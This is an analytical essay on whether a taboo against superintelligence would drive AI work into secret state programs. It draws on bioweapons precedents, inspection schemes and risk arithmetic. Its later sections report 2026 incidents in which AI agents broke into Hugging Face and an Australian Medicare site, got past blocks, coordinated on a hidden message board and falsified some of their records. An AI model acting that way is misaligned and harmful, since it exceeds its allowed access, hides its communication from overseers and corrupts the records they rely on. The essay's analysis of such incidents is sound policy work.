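The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons program for 17 years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Iraq hid its own from UN inspectors for four years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, after four years the same chips could train a model that would have needed 81 times as many at the start.

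A hidden program would probably improve its methods more slowly. If it managed a third of that pace, which is roughly what the MIRI team member expects if the top 500 researchers stopped, its methods would improve about fourfold in four years. A program with 100,000 chips might need 16 months to match Grok 4, so it could complete three efforts of that size in a delay as long as Iraq's. No one knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence. A four-year delay in finding the program would be far more dangerous if AI systems were doing the research, because its progress might not be slow in that case.

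Neither historical delay is a close guide to how long a secret AI program would stay hidden. Western governments suspected the Soviet program long before 1989, especially after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but they lacked a witness who could describe it. Iraq was mostly hiding a program that had already ended. Undiscovered programs are also missing from the record, so the true average delay may be longer than these two cases suggest.

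But discovery did not stop the Manhattan Project. The project stayed secret from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. His information helped the Soviet Union build the same weapon by 1949. A taboo without any agreed response to violations has a serious problem, because a government that discovers a rival's secret program may start its own.

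Even a government that wants to stop the program needs time after finding it. About two and a half years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's decree ending the Soviet program, and the work may not have fully stopped then. UNSCOM demolished Iraq's main plant 16 months after telling Iraq what it had concluded. A model is harder to get rid of than a plant, because its owner can copy it. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) writes that finding a forbidden training run provides "information, not a warning" once someone has finished and copied the model.

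### Whether disgrace would make insiders talk

People inside the program are the most likely source of an early warning, and a taboo might give them a reason to speak. An engineer who would otherwise feel bound to keep the secret may reconsider if they think the work is shameful and might kill everyone. Exposure would also do more damage to a government that had publicly condemned superintelligence, so a whistleblower would have more reason to expect a leak to achieve something.

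The Soviet program gives a rough idea of how often insiders talk. About 460 of its 65,000 staff officially knew that the work was for weapons, assuming the share was the same everywhere as at the Vector institute, and it took 17 years for one of them to reach the West with a full account. At that rate, a hidden AI program with 500 informed staff would face about a 6 percent chance of exposure each year and 22 percent over four years. If its staff were ten times as likely to talk, the chance would be 47 percent in the first year and 92 percent over four.

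This calculation relies on a single defector from a police state that rarely let its scientists travel. American insiders would probably be much more likely to talk than Soviet ones were, and Chinese insiders perhaps only a little more likely. If so, an American program would be discovered sooner than a Chinese one. American officials would know this, and some would cite it as a reason not to rely on the taboo.

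Stigma could also make the staff less likely to talk. It would already have driven away the researchers most troubled by the work and reduced the number of people who knew its purpose. Those who stayed would have to admit their own part in something disgraceful, and they might expect contempt at home and prison for breaking secrecy.

Governments can change some of these incentives without a treaty. Scher recommends secure channels for anonymous reports, rewards, and asylum that covers a whistleblower's family. He models the rewards on an American program for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The United States could offer asylum to Chinese AI researchers now, and China could do the same for Americans, though each would suspect that some of the arrivals were spies.

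Leaders could also declare publicly that secret frontier work is a serious offense, even for someone following orders. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled a file of nearly 700 pages, which congressional investigators used two years later. But Schlesinger wanted to know what his own agency had done. A leader who had approved a hidden AI program would probably not issue such an order, or would quietly exempt the program from it.

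The loss of open research would also make detection harder. Intelligence analysts can now compare a rival's systems with public models to judge whether the rival is ahead of what anyone could buy. Once public models stopped improving, analysts would gradually lose their sense of what a well-run laboratory could achieve with a given number of chips. An advanced model would be easier to notice in use, though, against frozen public models. If a government's hackers suddenly did things that no public model could help with, other governments would ask how. But that clue would appear only after the model existed, and a cautious government might never use the model in ways that revealed it.

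### A shadow project

The supervised "shadow" project that some people have suggested to MIRI's team is meant to reduce this ignorance during a halt. International authorities would give it only as many chips as they thought a cheater might have, and see how far it got. If the project achieved little in three years, governments could worry less about taking four years to catch a cheater. If it advanced quickly, they would know to spend more on inspections or lower the limits on permitted chips.

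The team member who discussed the idea was torn. Sometimes it seemed to him like ordinary security practice, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems. At other times it seemed like a dangerous pursuit of a threat that might not exist, because the authorities would be building what they had banned in order to learn whether someone else could. He also noted that if international supervision were enough to make superintelligence research safe, nobody would need a halt.

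The results would also depend heavily on the assumptions. His guess about the number of unmonitored chips covers a fiftyfold range, and the project's designers would have to pick a number within it. A project at the low end might give false reassurance. One at the high end would be a large frontier laboratory, with methods that would be valuable to any cheater who stole them. A safer version could stop well short of the frontier and measure only how quickly a small team improves an old model.

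Under a taboo alone, there would be no international authority to run a shadow project. If a national government ran its own and called it defensive, rivals would have no reason to believe it. A shadow project makes sense only if rivals can send observers into it.

### What inspectors could check

Several people who want to stop superintelligence have concluded that a taboo is safe only with checks that reach government programs. MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for such checks. Besides limiting training runs, it would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any training run above a hundredth of the treaty's limit before it began. Each country would also keep using its own intelligence services to monitor the other.

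In the draft, the two main threats to the agreement are hidden state projects inside member countries and countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, when they were writing, but that governments may build them as they realize what superintelligence could mean. This is a reason to start inspections early, before many are built.

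Its rules for inspecting a suspicious site are less reassuring, because a council made up at first of the United States and China would have to approve these "challenge inspections," and it can act only if its members agree. Unless the detailed inspection rules override this, either country could block a visit to its own sites, which are the ones its rival would most want to see.

Inspectors would probably do best by tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for hidden data centers because only a few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count chips at the factory, follow them to a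 declared building and install cameras there. Scher and Thiergart think such physical inspections could begin at once, while most of the more technical methods need years of research. One of these methods, explained in MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, would estimate a chip's rough location from how long its signals take to reach several known servers, but it would first need chips with better protection against tampering.

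Chip tracking is much less useful for controlling chips that governments already hold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on preventing misuse of known chips than on finding hidden ones. The two researchers think known and newly made chips will stay manageable, but that the search for hidden chips will fail first as better methods let smaller clusters do more. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, not whether a government would let inspectors in or what would happen after they caught someone.

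Inspectors would also have to learn what the declared chips were computing without seeing military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but probably could after about five years of serious work. One plan would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and add a jointly checked data center where both sides could test each other's claims without revealing the underlying data. Their forecast may hold up better than most because they deliberately assumed pessimistic conditions, including rapid progress in AI methods and heavy military use.

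A total halt would be easier to check than a limit, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is switched off without understanding what it was calculating. But a halt would be hugely disruptive, since it would also shut down the existing AI products that people use, which MIRI's draft is meant to preserve. Governments would have to choose between a halt they could check soon and a less disruptive limit they could check later.

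### A deal to give warning

The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is for reporting AI incidents. Daley considers a hypothetical, more demanding arrangement in which each country would declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it. A joint office would receive tamper-resistant records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to stop, and each would gain some protection against a sudden lead by the other.

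This deal suits governments that fear surprise more than they hope to win. A country that expects a large and lasting advantage from superintelligence would lose by announcing its progress. Daley therefore thinks the deal is plausible only if both sides doubt that an early lead would last.

A declaration system is also hard to combine with a taboo, because it allows governments to do frontier training if they admit it, while a taboo makes that training shameful. The more shameful the work became, the more an honest declaration would hurt a government at home, and the more tempted it would be to declare nothing. Negotiators could keep the declarations confidential between the two governments, but then the public would not know about the training that its disapproval is supposed to restrain.

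Daley thinks better monitoring could even make agreement harder. The records that reveal a forbidden run may also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power or how its laboratories organize their work. A government that fears spying will share fewer records, its rival will grow more suspicious and ask for more, and domestic opponents will cite the remaining doubt as proof that the deal cannot work.

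In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both inspection numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. As Daley points out, neither came from a scientific calculation. Governments would have to make the same judgment about AI.

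### The last doors to open

The most obvious objection to all these schemes is that a secret state program would be on a military site, where governments are least willing to admit inspectors. Russia never let foreign experts into its military biological laboratories, even after it had admitted to the Soviet program. The problem is worse for AI because the same chips may serve intelligence analysts, weapons designers and a permitted research project, so an inspector checking for one forbidden use could learn about all the other uses.

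Arms inspectors have dealt with part of this problem before. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They checked every truck that left the gate for banned missiles, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither group had free access to the assembly line, which is partly why both governments could accept the inspections. Inspectors of a military data center might similarly count the chips that went in and measure the power it used, without reading the files.

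The comparison with missiles works better for counting chips than for judging how they are used. Inspectors can identify a truck carrying a banned type of missile, but a chip looks the same whether it is running an old model or training a new one. Counting chips could still limit how much a military could do in secret, provided the cap was low and the count was complete.

Governments could also agree not to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses that forbade interference with a state's own monitoring and seven that forbade concealment. All 17 were in two-country treaties, mostly between Washington and Moscow. Washington and Beijing could copy these clauses without admitting foreign inspectors to their bases.

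The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, including a military one, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No government has used this power since the treaty took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that countries tend not to demand inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron, and few would want to accuse the United States or China, which are great powers themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from chips or power grids should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

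Automatic triggers would still depend on the two strongest countries agreeing to them in advance, and on rules that keep up with the technology. The 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still mostly work because the weapons have barely changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months.

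## Whether a secret program would be more dangerous than an open one

If a taboo pushed frontier work into a secret state program that advanced undetected for years, the world might be worse off, as critics of a taboo usually assume. Whether it would be depends on what the program replaced. The AI industry of 2026 is not fully open, since companies restrict some of their strongest models and mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about accidents. A secret program might also be safer than that industry in some ways.

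### Reasons to expect more danger

Outsiders find mistakes that developers miss. Anthropic let outside groups test Mythos Preview, and once a company sells a model, thousands of researchers and hobbyists look for its flaws. A secret program could use only testers with security clearances. Testers who worked for the agency running the program might hesitate to report that its most important project was unsafe.

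Companies can also learn from each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published a technical report. It said it hoped the lessons "may help the broader AI industry strengthen model containment" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two governments with rival secret programs would each have to learn the same lessons from their own accidents.

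Stigma would probably have driven out many researchers who worry about safety. Those who stayed could not ask a friend at another company whether a strange result was normal, and they would risk prison if they resigned and explained why in public.

The Pentagon has already asked for models that rarely refuse, and a defense ministry may also want one that is good at cyberattacks. Such a model could do more damage if it escaped, and a mistake during a real operation could start a war.

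Concentrated power is the hardest of these dangers to reverse. A company that built superintelligence would also have alarming power, but it would have rivals, and a government could regulate it or seize the system. Only the government's own courts and legislature could restrain a state program, and they cannot do so if they do not know it exists. Just four officials knew everything about the Soviet biological weapons program. If a group that small controlled superintelligence, it could use the system against domestic opponents as easily as against a foreign enemy.

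### Reasons to expect less

Companies rush partly because they fear losing customers and investors to each other. The head of a secret program who wanted six more months of testing would have to persuade a minister, but would not have to worry about a competitor's product launch. This advantage disappears if two governments are racing in secret.

A secret model would also have far fewer users. Some of OpenAI's billion or so users are looking for help with fraud or hacking. A few thousand vetted officials would misuse a model less often, though an intelligence agency could do more harm with it than a typical fraudster.

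A secret program's tighter security would make its model harder to steal, which matters because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Governments can vet staff and keep the program's computers off the internet. These measures sometimes fail, as when vetting missed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection. Still, an AI system on an isolated network would have fewer ways to escape than one with access to the web.

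A secret program cut off from the wider field would probably progress more slowly, which would leave more time to notice problems. That extra time would help less if nobody in the program had the job of looking for them.

Secrecy does not always make dangerous technology less safe. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines since the 1950s, keeps much of their design secret, and says it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy was just as secretive and had several, some fatal. American nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work without publishing it. A secret AI program could copy that arrangement, but it would need two competent teams, and stigma might leave it with barely enough people for one.

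### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. The wind carried them south over homes and a ceramics factory. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documents 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Matthew Meselson, who had lobbied Nixon's White House to end the American biological weapons program, led the study.

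The team worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been in the daytime that week. Sixty of them had worked, lived or attended military classes in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometers from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 and hardly ever during the rest of the month. The amount released may have been as little as a few milligrams and was probably less than a gram.

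Secrecy made the response worse. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until April 11. Officials then put up posters warning about uninspected meat and burned meat at highway checkpoints, although the victims had inhaled the spores. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But among those who died, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so a warning from the laboratory on the first day would have given doctors about a week to treat people before they fell ill.

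It is unclear when the laboratory's staff learned of the leak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later review, says that workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it before the machines ran for several hours. If that is right, someone probably realized the mistake quickly. Meselson and colleagues did not know the cause when they published.

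The cover story fooled well-informed people. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and Soviet journals reported in 1980 that people had eaten contaminated meat. In 1988, two of the Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States. Meselson and three of his future co-authors attended and found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Meselson had been asking for years to visit the city and finally did so in June 1992. A month earlier, the Russian press had quoted Boris Yeltsin, who ran the regional Communist Party in 1979, as saying that "our military developments were the cause". That September, the official in charge of Russia's biological disarmament expressed doubt about Yeltsin's explanation.

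Secrecy probably did not cause the Sverdlovsk leak, since an open vaccine plant can also lose a filter. But it kept the city from getting the right warning, and it let the program continue for another 13 years without having to explain the deaths. The comparison with AI is limited because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship. In the United States, public anger over the dead sheep in Utah helped end the germ program, and an American AI program that harmed people might also face an investigation if somebody connected the harm to the program.

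### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that an automated system had broken into its computers. It blamed an outside AI product but did not know whose, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI did not know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, which it disclosed on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

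OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days in OpenAI's offices. With a lot of help from AI, they read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Outsiders have never learned this much about a secret weapons laboratory within two months of an accident.

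OpenAI also limited the study. It chose the dates the researchers could examine, could remove any nonpublic information from their report, and let them quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. The study did not cover OpenAI's later fixes or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told reporters that this break-in was probably more important than the part his colleagues had studied, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Reporting such incidents was still voluntary in the United States.

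The researchers admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected how they wrote the report, but they stood by its conclusions. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records they checked, though only on a small scale. Officials overseeing a secret program would have to rely on similar records, probably without a second group to check them.

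### How late Australia learned about Medicare

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. It got past several blocks and reached files that were not public. Australia's own systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12, during a review of past tests that it began because of Hugging Face. On September 10, 84 days after the break-in, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Staff there saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on September 19, and Prime Minister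 Anthony Albanese told the public on September 23.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that in between, on September 16, OpenAI published six incident reports that did not appear to include this one. OpenAI's rules put cases that affect other organizations on a slower track. Australian officials were not eager for publicity either. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly without mutual agreement.

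Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said OpenAI was checking tests back to November 2025 for other break-ins and would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

| What the public learned | Who disclosed it | Whether a classified program could have withheld it |
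|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Probably not, unless it persuaded the company to keep quiet |
| The intruders were a developer's own test models | OpenAI | Yes |
| About 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Yes, along with the agents' records |
| An agent had entered the Medicare website | Albanese, after OpenAI's email | Yes, because Australia had not noticed |
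| The developer had known for about a month before telling Australia | OpenAI and the released documents | Yes |

The Medicare disclosure depended on earlier disclosures. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and the public attention led OpenAI to look for similar cases. A classified program could have read Hugging Face's announcement, searched its own records and quietly fixed the problem. It might have warned Australia privately, since the United States and Australia share intelligence, but the Australian public would probably not have heard about it.

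These cases also weaken the argument that fewer users would make a secret program safer. Both break-ins happened during internal tests, with models that lacked the usual safeguards, so a program with no customers could have had the same accidents. A program short of chips might have had fewer, because it would run fewer agents than the tens of thousands OpenAI launched in the July experiments. If it had kept its test computers off the internet, and the separation had held, its agents could not have reached Hugging Face.

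### A break-even calculation

Even if a secret program is more dangerous than an open industry, a taboo could still reduce the overall danger, because it might also stop the work altogether. The following numbers are invented. Suppose open development carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a taboo that holds carries 1 percent, and a secret program that follows a taboo carries 25 percent. If the chance that the taboo leads to a secret program is *s*, the total risk under the taboo, in percent, is

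(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 25 = 1 + 24*s*.

This equals the 10 percent risk from open development when *s* is 9/24, or 37.5 percent. The taboo therefore does more harm than good only if it is more than 37.5 percent likely to produce a secret program.

| Invented assumption | Risk without a taboo | Risk from secret work | Chance of secret work above which the taboo loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 25% | 37.5% |
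| A safer secret program | 10% | 15% | 64% |
| A 20% chance of a secret program even without a taboo | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| Two independent secret programs under a taboo | 10% | 44% | 21% |

The third case matters because a government might start a secret program even without a taboo. The risk is then 80 percent of 10 plus 20 percent of 25, or 13 percent, which makes the taboo look better. This assumes the secret program replaces the open industry. If the two ran side by side and their risks were independent, the threshold would be about 56 percent.

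A taboo can reduce risk even if it makes secret work more likely. With the invented figures used earlier, a taboo raises the chance of a secret program from 30 percent to 45 percent but lowers the risk from 14.5 percent to 11.8 percent.

Before any secret program exists, governments could also require classified projects to report accidents to a separate agency and let that agency's cleared staff test their models. This is one way to get the safer secret program in the table. But campaigners might not want to propose safety rules for work they are trying to make unthinkable.

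### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out when a catastrophe would happen. A secret program that took 20 years would give everyone more time than an industry that took five, and researchers might use the extra time to make AI safer. But some of that research requires studying advanced models, which the public would not have. Bostrom would also count the delay as a harm, because people would die while waiting for better medicine.

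A taboo might also hold for only ten years. If open development then resumed with the same 10 percent risk as before, the total risk would be about 10.9 percent, slightly more than if there had been no taboo. The ten years would be worthwhile only if people used them to make later development safer, or if they valued the extra time for its own sake. Cutting the later risk to about 9 percent would break even, provided no secret program appeared.

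The word "catastrophe" also leaves out who ends up in control. A secret program might work exactly as intended and leave a few officials with permanent power. Suppose the chance of this is 20 percent with a secret program, 5 percent with open development, and zero if the taboo holds, and that such an outcome is half as bad as a catastrophe. The threshold then falls from 37.5 percent to about 34. For someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, it would be about 32 percent. It would also matter which government ran the program, because most people would judge an American program and a Chinese one differently.

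The largest problem is that people disagree about every input. Someone who thinks open development has only a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise accepts the starting numbers, should oppose a taboo if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of producing a secret program. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, might put the risk at 90 percent for open development and 95 percent for a secret program. That person should oppose a taboo only if it has more than about a 95 percent chance of producing a secret program. The two could agree about everything that happened at Sverdlovsk and Hugging Face, because they disagree mainly about how dangerous open development is.
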